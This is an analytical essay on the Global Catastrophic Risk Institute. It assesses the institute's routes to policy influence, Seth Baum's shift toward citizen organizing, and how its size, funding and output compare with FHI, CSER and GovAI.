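### Direct advice, mainstreaming and co-benefits

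In the direct approach, researchers give their findings to decision-makers, who take them into account. Baum and Barrett cite Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who said that research on nuclear winter had influenced him to act against the nuclear danger. They add that the astronomer Carl Sagan, then at the height of his fame, did much to draw attention to the research.

Baum and Barrett think direct advice often fails, for two reasons. Many people don't share the ethics behind it, because they care less about distant or future people, or because they judge actions by rules or character instead of results. People may also have cultural, political or economic motives to ignore the findings, as many do with climate science and vaccines. The second reason is the stronger one, because even an official who cares only about the next election has plenty of reason to prevent a nuclear war.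 President Kennedy reportedly told a friend during the Cuban missile crisis that such decisions would be easy if it weren't for the people who hadn't lived yet, but Baum and Barrett point out that his decision was incredibly difficult even without considering those people.

Mainstreaming connects a neglected risk to an issue people already care about. Specialists in natural hazards developed the technique after finding that people in great danger from such hazards often had other priorities, such as economic development, so the specialists built protection into development work. Baum and Barrett's example is the Ukraine crisis of 2014, which revived interest in US-Russia relations and so gave people an opening to talk about nuclear weapons. Baum used the technique himself in March 2014, when he published an article in The Huffington Post that named world peace and nuclear war as the best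 and worst outcomes of the crisis.

But attention to the popular issue doesn't always help with the neglected one. Baum and Barrett also suggest bringing superintelligence into debates about unemployment, since AI may automate many jobs. A government that agreed might respond with retraining and better unemployment benefits, neither of which would make a superintelligence safer.

The co-benefits approach avoids that problem by promoting actions that reduce the risk whatever people's reasons for taking them. Someone who cycles to work for the exercise cuts emissions as much as someone who does it for the climate, and advocates don't even have to mention catastrophe. Such actions are plentiful for environmental risks, where Baum and Barrett also list healthier diets and lower energy bills, but it is hard to think of anything people already want for themselves that would contain a dangerous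 AI.

All three approaches depend on what Baum and Barrett call stakeholder engagement, a two-way conversation with decision-makers. Researchers use it to learn which actions to leave out of the knapsack and how much it would take to persuade a reluctant official. In 2015 Baum said that most of GCRI's engagement had been on nuclear weapons. He had been spending time at the United Nations with diplomats and activists, and much of the best engagement happened in private conversations.

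### Grading the evidence of influence

GCRI's influence is hard to trace because private conversations leave few records. Evidence of it falls into four grades. A citation shows that somebody knew of the work. A consultation shows that an institution wanted to hear from GCRI. A changed text is a law, treaty, standard or official report containing GCRI's wording, and a changed decision is something officials did that they wouldn't otherwise have done. Baum has said that everything GCRI does is oriented towards reducing the risk, and by that standard only changed decisions really count.

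The best-known citation is in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The table grades it along with the other main candidates:

| Candidate | Highest grade the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| National Academies study of nuclear risk, 2023 | Citation |
| Research for the Department of Homeland Security, 2013–2016 | Consultation |
| Diplomatic meetings on nuclear weapons, 2014–2015 | Consultation |
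| National Academies workshop, 2021, and NASA meeting, 2022 | Consultation |
| Barrett's guidance on AI risk management | Changed text is plausible but unproven |
| Barrett's government post, from 2024 | Consultation |
| Work on food after a catastrophe by a former collaborator | No effect on government shown |

The National Academies carried out the study at the request of the Department of Defense, so a citation there puts the work in front of a relevant audience. The reference list includes the 2013 model of inadvertent nuclear war by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, but nothing with Baum as lead author, so it omits both of GCRI's larger nuclear models from 2018. (The "S. Baum" listed as co-author of a 1973 study of economic recovery after a nuclear attack is someone else, since Seth Baum was born in 1980.) Martin Hellman's proposal that scientific and engineering bodies estimate how often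 deterrence fails eventually led Congress to mandate the study, so GCRI can't claim credit for its existence.

The Department of Homeland Security has also funded GCRI. Baum lists four grants, three for successive stages of one project on catastrophic risks from emerging technologies and one for a study of how failures in computer authentication could inform security decisions. The title of the last grant for the technology project begins with "Transitioning", which suggests a plan to put the results to use. The two renewals are a sign that the department found the project worthwhile, but they don't show that anyone changed a plan because of it.

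Baum had the most contact with diplomats in 2014 and 2015. In April 2014 he spoke on nuclear winter and safer deterrence at a meeting of experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, hosted by the United States in New York. Those five countries have nearly all of the world's nuclear weapons. A year later he published his proposal for a worldwide limit of about 50 weapons, but none of the five has adopted it. He spoke to informal audiences as well as diplomats. In April 2015 he gave a talk called "Please hold your farts until after the nuclear war" at Nerd Nite, an informal lecture series in Brooklyn. Less than four weeks later he spoke on nuclear winter at the UN conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

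GCRI's work may have come closest to changing an official text through a conference in Vienna in December 2014, organized by the Austrian foreign ministry, where Baum spoke on the risk of nuclear war. Austria ended the conference with a pledge to work for a ban on nuclear weapons, and Baum wrote an article the next month urging support for the pledge. It helped lead to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty's preamble mentions the danger of a detonation by accident or miscalculation, which was GCRI's subject. But many other people at the conference had been making the same point, some of them for decades, and the treaty's text doesn't include sources for its wording.

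The later consultations were more technical. In December 2021 Baum spoke at a National Academies workshop about the difficulty of dealing with rare events. In July 2022 he spoke at a meeting run by NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office about the long-term effects of asteroid impacts. Invitations like these suggest that specialists take him seriously, but they don't show what the audience did after hearing him.

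Barrett may have had more effect than Baum. While at Berkeley, he led the writing of a guide that helps developers of general-purpose AI apply the voluntary risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. A company that follows the guide changes what it does, which most research papers don't achieve. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a company adopted a practice because of a particular guide, and the credit would go mostly to Berkeley.

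In late 2024, according to GCRI, Barrett became a senior technical advisor at the National Risk Management Center, part of the Homeland Security agency that protects American computer networks and infrastructure. He had spent 13 years working on GCRI's methods, and the center's risk analysis is supposed to inform decisions. The job is an achievement for him but weak evidence of GCRI's influence, because he was already a professional risk analyst when he helped found the institute and might well have gotten such a job anyway.

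Another path runs through David Denkenberger, who worked with Baum on food supplies after a catastrophe and later helped found the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, or ALLFED. The two organizations were close enough that the *Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) Progress Report* includes a disclaimer that it isn't GCRI's official position. An organization devoted to one of GCRI's subjects is a lasting result, even if Denkenberger had started on that subject independently. But governments have been slow to respond. According to *Tips for advancing GCR and food resilience policy*, people in the field had never seen a government grant for resilience to a catastrophe that cools the planet, and getting one would be "a huge milestone". An institute with one employee would also find it hard to follow the document's advice to form relationships quickly in the United States, where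 political appointees come and go.

None of this is a documented case of GCRI changing a decision. GCRI's last annual report before Baum's change of direction lists publications and advising work, but no policy changes. Influence can take a long time to show. The interview that Baum and Barrett cite for Gorbachev's remark about nuclear winter appeared in 2000, 17 years after Sagan was writing about the research, and without it nobody would know what Gorbachev thought. So GCRI may have had effects that nobody has recorded. It could find out more with little effort by asking the officials it briefed what they did with the advice.

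### The argument against neutral advice

Since 2025 Baum has had a deeper doubt, which is that advising officials may be the wrong job. Baum explains in a summary from July 2026 that he saw two fundamental threats to the United States, extreme catastrophe and the loss of democracy, and feared that the 2024 election and the Trump administration had increased both. He responded by reading political science and writing a series on democracy and global catastrophic risk:

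- April 2025: the decline of public participation in American politics, and his own "uncomfortable role" in it.
- October 2025: how governments make decisions, with a critique of "abundance", the view that too much procedure stops the country from building things.
- January 2026: research finding that many Americans think the status quo is already a catastrophe, for which Baum uses the word "statusquotastrophe".
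- February 2026: the political orders of the New Deal and neoliberalism, and the one he would like to see next, "democratic welfarism".
- May 2026: how moneyed interests can block good policy, and how to push back.
- June 2026: the record of policy advocacy with and without much citizen participation.
- July 2026: how citizens come together to build political power.

Baum concluded that the Trump administration is a major problem but that many of the causes are much older. He argues that American political culture became more individualistic and more corrupt from around the 1970s. People grew more tolerant of inequality, took less part in civic life and lost faith in government to solve social problems. This weakened democracy and made it harder to deal with catastrophic risks.

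In Baum's view, risk experts contributed by giving politically neutral analysis straight to officials. He values much of that work, but he thinks it "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process" and creates no organized force that can push back when officials make bad decisions. He proposes that experts help citizens organize. Organized citizens can help elect better politicians, press them to vote for better policies, and supply the civic groups needed to put those policies into practice.

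The series has precedents in Baum's earlier work. He gave a talk on democracy, technocracy and climate policy in 2011, and chaired a session on technocracy and democracy at the Society for Risk Analysis in 2012. When he taught geography at Pennsylvania State University in the fall of 2009, 46 of his students published 49 opinion pieces and letters, mostly in local newspapers. He also hadn't always been neutral. In the summer of 2009 he urged the Senate to pass a climate bill, and in December 2016 he wrote about what Trump's election meant for catastrophic risk.

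Baum's argument contains two claims that need separate tests. One, that neutral advice harms democracy, is hard to accept as it stands, because GCRI publishes its research for anyone to read and elected officials who take good advice still answer to voters. The complaint has some merit for risk experts as a group, since a profession that talks only to officials leaves citizens less able to judge those officials. It applies much less to GCRI, which has too little record of influence to have crowded anyone out.

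The other claim is that organized citizens get better results. The point about pushing back matters most here, because a policy that depends on one sympathetic official may end when that official leaves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that private advice has a 1% chance of winning a policy that lasts four years, until the next administration cancels it. A citizens' campaign that costs the same and wins a policy lasting 20 years would do as well with a 0.2% chance of success. The real numbers would have to come from history.

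### Arms control, climate and data centers

Baum's summary relies on three cases. He writes that citizens across the United States organized in the 1980s for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union, and that this helped end the Cold War and may have prevented a large nuclear war. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to call for an end to the arms race, and five years later the superpowers agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles.

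But Baum and Barrett's best example of direct advice also comes from the 1980s. If Gorbachev acted partly because of research on nuclear winter, scientists deserve some of the credit that Baum now gives to protesters. The protests also failed in the short run. The United States began stationing new missiles in Western Europe in late 1983, after some of the largest demonstrations in the continent's history, and Reagan won 49 states the following year. The two explanations are compatible, since Sagan reached Gorbachev partly because he was famous. The case supports using both routes, but it doesn't show that citizens succeed where experts fail.

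The climate case looks more like an experiment. Baum says in the 2010s climate advocates fell short with a narrow insider strategy, then succeeded after engaging the grassroots. Two bills roughly fit this pattern. The climate bill Baum had supported in 2009 passed the House after long negotiations with business and environmental groups but died in the Senate in 2010. After years of protests by young activists, Congress passed much more generous climate subsidies in 2022.

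The two bills also differed in other ways. The first needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, while the second went through a budget procedure that required only 50 votes plus the vice president's. Two senators settled the second bill's final terms in private. Activists probably helped put climate at the top of the Democrats' agenda, but the lower vote threshold would also have helped an advocate with no grassroots support. Congress cut back many of the law's tax credits in July 2025, less than three years after passing them, so mass participation did not protect the law as one would expect from Baum's argument.

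His third case, which is still going on, is public opposition to data centers. He writes that it is changing policy and hurting AI companies' business models, and he considers this good. The opposition has certainly got politicians' attention faster than any fault tree analysis has. But most opponents are worried about things like electricity bills, water and noise. If a company agreed to pay the neighbors' power bills, much of the opposition might disappear, and the AI would be no safer. The arms control movement, by contrast, asked for measures that would reduce the risk itself. Delay may still be useful if developers or governments spend the extra time on safety, though the companies may build somewhere else.

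Insiders have also succeeded by the route Baum now doubts, without a mass movement. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, a few specialists briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar on the danger of loose nuclear weapons. Congress then voted money to secure and dismantle them, although aid to Moscow was unpopular. The program went on to deactivate more than 7,000 warheads, which is about as close as the field comes to a proven reduction in catastrophic risk.

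### When citizens are wrong

Baum's own example of a harmful movement is the opposition to nuclear power, which he blames on misperceptions about the risks of different energy sources. He has long held this view. In 2015 he published one article urging Japan to restart more of its reactors and another urging Austria to lead the way on nuclear power.

Austria is an awkward case for Baum, who supported its pledge on nuclear weapons and criticized its policy on nuclear power within a single year. Its voters narrowly rejected the country's first nuclear power station in a 1978 referendum, and the same dislike of everything nuclear probably helps explain why its government later campaigned against nuclear weapons. Experts who help build a movement can't count on it to take only the positions they agree with.

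Baum answers that the quality of the outcome depends on what citizens are fighting for, and that technical expertise can inform this. But the opponents of nuclear power had experts too. When a reviewer wrote that many of the people first concerned about nuclear power were scientists, Baum objected that plenty of scientists and engineers in the industry dislike the strict rules that followed, and mentioned that his father had been one of its engineers. Both may be right. Baum and Barrett have also written that nuclear power can add to the risk from nuclear weapons, so even by their account some of the opposition had a sound basis. And if experts decide which movements rest on misperceptions, they keep much of the power that Baum wants them to share.

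Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, raise a more general doubt. John Rawls argued that people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it would insist on democracy. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also care a great deal about existential risk, and that it is doubtful whether democracy always minimizes it. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks democracy and reducing existential risk can never conflict. It is a weaker objection to Baum, who needs only the narrower claim that more participation would help in the United States today. Showing that some undemocratic system would do better would take a separate argument.

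There is some evidence that ordinary people choose well when they have time to study a problem. A citizens' assembly is a group, usually chosen by lot, that hears from experts before it decides. *Democratic resilience* cites a 2023 compilation of such assemblies on climate change in the European Union, in which the assemblies' recommendations were generally much stricter than their governments' policies. Nobody had yet held one on global catastrophic risk. Doing so would be a cheap way to test Baum's hope that expertise can inform citizens without replacing them, but it wouldn't give citizens the power he argues they lack.

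*How the United States lost the faith of its citizens* reports the evidence that is most discouraging for Baum. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that, after accounting for economic elites and organized interest groups, the views of ordinary Americans had virtually no independent effect on policy. Mass-membership groups, the kind Baum wants to rebuild, also had little effect. Baum could reasonably reply that the data cover 1981 to 2002, after the decline in civic life he describes, and that the result supports his worry about money in politics. But those years also include the arms control movement, his best example of citizens winning, so either that movement was an exception or its effects were smaller than he thinks.

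### What a charity can do, and what it might lose

GCRI can't legally do everything that Baum recommends. It tells its donors that it is a project of a public charity, and US law forbids public charities to support or oppose candidates for office. That rules out the first item on Baum's list, helping to elect better politicians. It also rules out a campaign based on an example Baum and Barrett gave in 2017, in which supporting Democrats on the issues voters already care about would reduce the risk from climate change. Baum can still do these things in his own time.

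Charities may lobby for or against laws, within limits. Under the rule that many charities choose, one with a budget of $300,000, about what GCRI had in 2020, could spend $60,000 a year on lobbying. Only a quarter of that, $15,000, could go on urging the public to contact legislators, so the law limits the citizen route more tightly than the insider one. GCRI's lobbying would also count towards the limit for its fiscal sponsor, which has other projects. These limits don't apply to research or general education about how citizens organize, so they don't affect the series itself.

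GCRI could also lose access to officials by taking sides. An administration that Baum has publicly called a major problem has little reason to ask for his advice. But he already had little access. The grants from Homeland Security ended in 2016, and the last government agency meeting listed among the invited talks on his 2025 CV was at NASA in 2022. The greater danger is that voters could come to see catastrophic risk as one party's cause, because its advocates would then lose ground every time that party lost an election. As Baum and Barrett note, support for climate policy in the United States often follows party lines, while AI safety so far has champions in both parties, such as the Republican Doug Fiefia in Utah and the Democrat Alex Bores in New York.

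It is also unclear what one researcher can contribute to a mass movement. GCRI has no members or local chapters, and so far its new direction consists mostly of articles about organizing. These might help if existing groups read them. An environmental or peace organization could benefit from someone who knows which of its demands would do the most to prevent a catastrophe, and advising such a group would suit Baum better than starting his own movement.

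### World peace and the military

Five of the 12 pieces Baum lists for January to August 2026 belong to the democracy series. The two most ambitious of the others are about war.

Baum asked in the title of an April 2025 article whether advancing world peace was a way to address global catastrophic risk. In *The GCRI Symposium on World Peace*, from March 2026, others discuss whether peace is worth pursuing and the practical options for pursuing it. Baum's case for the subject comes from integrated assessment. Better relations between rival countries would help with several problems at once, because the countries would be less likely to fight and would find it easier to cooperate on other catastrophic risks.

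The obvious objection is that everybody already wants peace but nobody knows how to get it, so practical options matter more than the merits of peace. A small institute would have to find a specific step that governments or peace groups have overlooked. The timing, at least, was apt, since Baum was also writing that month about the war in Iran, which he called a lesson in "tragically bad high-stakes decision-making". Peace has also drawn more ordinary people into politics than almost any other issue in this field. But the symposium consists of articles by distinguished experts, so its subject fits Baum's new interest in citizens better than its method does.

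*The Complex Relationship Between Militaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*, published in August 2026, is closer to GCRI's older work. Baum's co-authors have long experience in military affairs and international security. The paper surveys everything armed forces do that could raise or lower the risk, including their research on new technology, environmental damage, space activities and role in managing catastrophes. An army that burns a lot of fuel and develops dangerous weapons may also be the only organization able to deliver food after a disaster. Someone who studied only nuclear war or only climate change would miss some of these effects.

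A report like this needs readers in defense ministries, because soldiers take orders from officials, not local activists. Baum evidently hasn't given up on informing the people in charge. Citizens could also use the report, for example to argue that part of a defense budget should go to disaster relief, but someone would first have to turn its survey of military effects into a demand people could campaign for.

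## Compared with centers inside rich universities

A defense ministry may be more likely to read a report from Oxford or Cambridge than one from an institute with a single employee. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) worked on nearly everything that could end or transform civilization, and also did a lot of philosophy. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) covers much the same risks as GCRI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as a program within FHI and left Oxford in 2021, advises governments and companies on AI.

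The money rows in this table mix spending, grants and reserves, because the four organizations publish different kinds of figures. The last row uses the same grades of influence as before: citation, consultation, changed text and changed decision.

| | GCRI | FHI | CSER | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years active | Since 2011 | 2005–2024 | Since 2012 | Since about 2016; outside Oxford since 2021 |
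| Money, 2018–2019 | Spent $140,000 in 2018 and $250,000 in 2019 | One grant of £13.3 million | Spent £801,000 in 2018–19 | Part of FHI |
| Money, 2021 | Spent about $400,000 | Not allowed to raise funds | Spent $1.3 million | About $3.5 million in reserve |
| Latest figure | Main grant of $53,000 in 2024 | Closed | – | Spent $11.9 million in 2025 |
| Staff | 5 at peak, now 1 | About 40 at peak | At least 10 listed members | 40 at the end of 2025 |
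| Risks covered | All | All | All | AI |
| Publications | 9 in 2021 | 40 journal papers from late 2005 to mid-2007 | – | 28 in 2025 |
| Highest grade of policy effect | Consultation | Changed text (a UN report) | Consultation | Changed text (an EU code) |

CSER is the closest match to GCRI in subject. It spent about $1 million in 2018–19, seven times GCRI's 2018 budget and four times its 2019 budget. By 2021 the ratio was about three to one. Larks had earlier called GCRI's productivity "especially noteworthy" compared with that of groups with about ten times the money.

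### What a university provides

A university's name makes officials more willing to listen, and GCRI has not matched the attention that FHI received from them. The British parliament invited eight FHI staff to give presentations, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in 2015. Toby Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to the UN's 2020 Human Development Report, and a British prime minister quoted his book *The Precipice* to the General Assembly.

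Some of that attention came from the books rather than from Oxford, but a book takes years to write, and somebody has to pay the author. Bostrom started one on existential risk in 2009, found that the chapter on AI was growing too long, and published it as *Superintelligence* in 2014. FHI's funding then rose substantially. Even at the end of 2021, GCRI's reserves would have lasted less than two years, so it could hardly have planned a five-year project.

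Independent scholars can gain some standing from their affiliations and co-authors. CSER's page on Baum lists two further affiliations, the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science and a Columbia University center that studies environmental decisions. It also lists a report he wrote with nine others, including Catherine Rhodes, who once led CSER.

GCRI has less access to students and colleagues than a university center has. In 2018 FHI started paying promising young researchers to spend two years at the institute, and began funding doctoral students from subjects as far apart as law and zoology. Sandberg recalls that he often failed to reach his office in the morning because colleagues drew him into research conversations on the way. Such chance conversations are rare at GCRI, where everyone works remotely.

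People also move between the centers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's administrator before he became CSER's founding executive director. He now sits with Ord on the board of GovAI, which has left Oxford but still has ties to these centers.

Universities also give their centers access to academic grants. FHI's first major project had European Union funding, and the European Research Council later awarded it €2 million. Between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of FHI's money came from the Oxford Martin School, which is part of the university and was endowed by the entrepreneur James Martin. Baum's list of GCRI's major grants includes no comparable source of funding.

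This money came with conditions. In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg says they sometimes worked on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". They first had to study the ethics of human enhancement, much as GCRI later had to fit its integrated assessment around paid work on AI. Unrestricted money from the foundation Open Philanthropy freed FHI from these constraints while it was still part of Oxford. So a center's freedom to set its own agenda seems to depend more on the terms of its grants than on whether it belongs to a university.

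A rich university doesn't necessarily share its wealth with its centers. The University of Cambridge had £1,973.8 million of income from its academic activities in 2024–25, including £605.0 million in research grants. The budget of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) a few years earlier was about 0.05% of that total. CSER still has to raise its own money, and the university seeks public donations for it through a fundraising page, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The main advantage of being inside the university is having posts that outlast a single project. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists an assistant professor among the members, as well as research associates and managers.

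### What Oxford took back

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. This was over $17 million at the exchange rate of the time, more than nine times the total of the grants on Baum's list. FHI never spent a large part of it. The faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds.

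Sandberg describes years of friction before that. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. Outside faculty members on the appointment panels expected conventional academic careers, which made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines and sometimes blocked candidates from under-represented groups. Because the university made it so hard to fire anyone, FHI offered two- or three-year contracts and renewed perhaps 30% of them. Universities also commonly charge overheads on grants, often well above the 6.5% that GCRI's fiscal sponsor took.

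Researchers left the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) during the freeze. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough calls FHI one of the "quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world".

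This is mostly FHI's side of the story. Sandberg worked there for many years and admits that his account is biased and incomplete, and the faculty might explain its reasons differently. He also partly blames FHI for putting too little effort into university politics, misjudging how its messages would sound to the rest of Oxford, and keeping its informal structure after outgrowing it.

GCRI shrank because it couldn't pay the people it was free to hire, while FHI had money but couldn't hire. Baum can change GCRI's direction without asking a committee, but GCRI has no faculty to keep its staff employed for another year when a donor stops giving. FHI's experience suggests that a university's protection is also unreliable, though CSER has lasted more than a decade at Cambridge, so centers like these don't inevitably lose their faculty's support.

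### Who publishes the field's research

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues made the first systematic count of the field's literature. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They grouped documents that cited the same sources and discarded groups on unrelated subjects (such as the "existential risk" a patient feels during an illness), leaving 1,105 documents.

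Baum and David Denkenberger had published the most. Baum was the dominant author in the group on foundations, which covers definitions, methods and the value of the long-term future. Many of the most prolific authors worked at GCRI, CSER, FHI or ALLFED, the food-resilience organization that Denkenberger helped found. GCRI was far smaller than FHI, so its presence on that list is impressive.

It is harder to say how far GCRI's share of the literature exceeds its share of the people, because OpenAlex mainly records universities rather than the centers inside them, so Jehn and colleagues couldn't count papers by institute. The field produces around 150 documents a year, and GCRI listed nine publications for 2022, when it had a core team of four. If all nine counted, those four people and their co-authors produced about 6% of the total, which is a rough upper estimate. Many of the 150 documents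 mention catastrophic risk only in passing, so GCRI's share of the work focused on the subject could be higher.

But the search may favor GCRI. It covered the full text where OpenAlex had it, so a paper could match just because it printed Baum's affiliation, which contains the words "Global Catastrophic Risk". CSER's name could have the same effect with "existential risk", while the names of FHI, ALLFED and GovAI contain neither phrase. The later filtering would remove an unrelated paper about medicine, but it might keep one of Baum's on the ethics of present-day AI.

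The method also misses a lot of GovAI's work. For example, a GovAI report on whether data centers are cheaper to build in the United Arab Emirates need not use either phrase, but it may matter more to a government than another paper on how to define existential risk.

As Jehn and colleagues point out, publishing many papers doesn't show influence either. By citations and OpenAlex's relevance score, the most prominent works are Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, the 2008 book he edited with Milan Ćirković, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of them. The 2002 paper is older than FHI, but the three books came out while Bostrom and Ord worked there. Baum has written more papers, but other researchers cite Bostrom and Ord more.

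The review partly supports GCRI's complaint about specialization. Work on foundations and governance made up a larger share of the literature before 2010 than it has since, and AI and climate change are now the most studied topics. One newer specialty, on food and resilience, grew directly out of the foundational work. A small institute can help start a subject like that, which another organization then develops.

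### GovAI outside Oxford

The Governance of AI Program became FHI's largest team within a few years. According to Sandberg, it left in 2021 to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. It already had a reputation, was affiliated with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity close to many of the field's donors, and ended 2021 with about $3.5 million. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization".

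During that year GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17, adding more researchers than GCRI has ever had on its core team. The full-time staff, including visitors and operations, rose from around 30 to 40. Spending nearly doubled to $11.9 million, about 30 times GCRI's budget in its best year. About 60% went on staff and 20% on facilities and equipment, including a new office in London. GovAI planned to expand the research team by another 25–50% in 2026.

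GovAI has also replaced a university's supply of students with its own three-month fellowships. It received 18,000 applications for them in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and took 81 fellows (the director's letter gives 74). About 60% of former fellows hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. GCRI has no such figure for its advising program. GovAI's figure doesn't show how many fellows would have found those jobs anyway, and people chosen from so many applicants tend to have other options.

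GovAI's researchers don't publish noticeably more per person than GCRI's. The report lists 28 publications, some led by outsiders, which is 1.6 for each of the 17 researchers. GCRI published 1.7 to 2.5 per person. GovAI spent about $425,000 per publication, against GCRI's $44,000 in 2021, but the comparison is unfair because much of GovAI's money pays for fellowships, events and advice.

The extra money does buy things that GCRI found too expensive, including careful risk analysis. GovAI's Luca Righetti used historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events to estimate how much AI could increase the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. If AI made another 10% of people with science degrees able to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, he estimated that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.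 Expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar middle estimates, though all were very uncertain.

This is the kind of calculation Baum and Barrett have argued for since 2011, with more outside checking than they could usually afford. But it covers only one route to one kind of catastrophe, so it can't show whether a government should spend its next million on biosecurity or on reducing nuclear risk.

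Money also lets staff spend time working with officials. GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. GovAI also lent staff to the British government and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Many other people worked on the code, but a named role in drafting it is much better evidence of influence than an invitation to give a talk.

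GovAI shows that an institute can grow large and influential outside a university, but it is weaker evidence that an institute can start outside one.

### Four explanations for GCRI's size

Baum puts some of the blame on funders who prefer work on single risks. Sorting the organizations by subject and legal home gives a crude test:

| | All the risks | Only AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a university | FHI, about 40 staff; CSER, at least 10 members | GovAI until 2021, FHI's largest team |
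| Outside a university | GCRI, never more than 5 | GovAI since 2021, 40 staff by 2025 |

The combination of a broad agenda and independence may have kept GCRI tiny. Neither is enough by itself, since FHI and CSER had broad agendas without being tiny and GovAI did not shrink after leaving Oxford. A donor may trust a famous university to spend money on everything at once but want an independent group to have a definite specialty. GCRI is the only institute in the table with both traits, so nobody can tell whether the combination is bad or GCRI was unlucky.

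FHI doesn't fit its cell neatly either. Its budget grew quickly after a book about AI came out, and its largest team worked on AI, so donors may have been paying for the AI work and tolerating the rest.

GCRI was working mostly on AI by 2021 and then lost nearly all its staff while GovAI was growing, so donors' turn towards AI doesn't explain the decline. At most, donors wanted a different kind of AI work, more closely tied to AI companies and current legislation than GCRI's surveys of AGI projects or its work on the ethics of nonhuman life.

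GCRI's weaker ties to the main donors fit the record better. FHI helped start the effective altruism movement, which many of the field's donors belong to, and ran a joint project with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became FHI's most important funder and also supports GovAI. GCRI's list of funding includes Open Philanthropy money only once, indirectly, through the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from that round, while GCRI received $100,000.

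GCRI had some ties to the university centers through its funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both GCRI and GovAI, and Jaan Tallinn, who gave to GCRI through that fund, also co-founded CSER. A donor who knows an institute well may still decide that its work isn't worth paying for, as Oliver Habryka's doubts about GCRI's research suggest. Outsiders can't tell whether a donor who didn't fund GCRI considered it and said no or never seriously considered it.

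The same difficulty applies to management. In GCRI's report for 2024, Baum takes responsibility for its size but doesn't say which decisions he regrets. Sandberg admits management failures at FHI, which still reached 40 people. Management mistakes therefore don't always keep an institute small, but a rich institute can survive them for longer. One or two donors provided most of GCRI's budget, so it could have lost half its staff by handling one of those relationships badly.

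These comparisons are enough to reject the simplest explanations, that GCRI stayed small just because it was independent or because it studied every risk. They can't separate weak fundraising from distant donors, because either would lead to the same years without grants. GCRI could help by publishing the applications it made after 2021 and the replies it got. The donors' judgment would be the more likely cause if GCRI applied many times and was often refused, and management would be if it applied only a few times.
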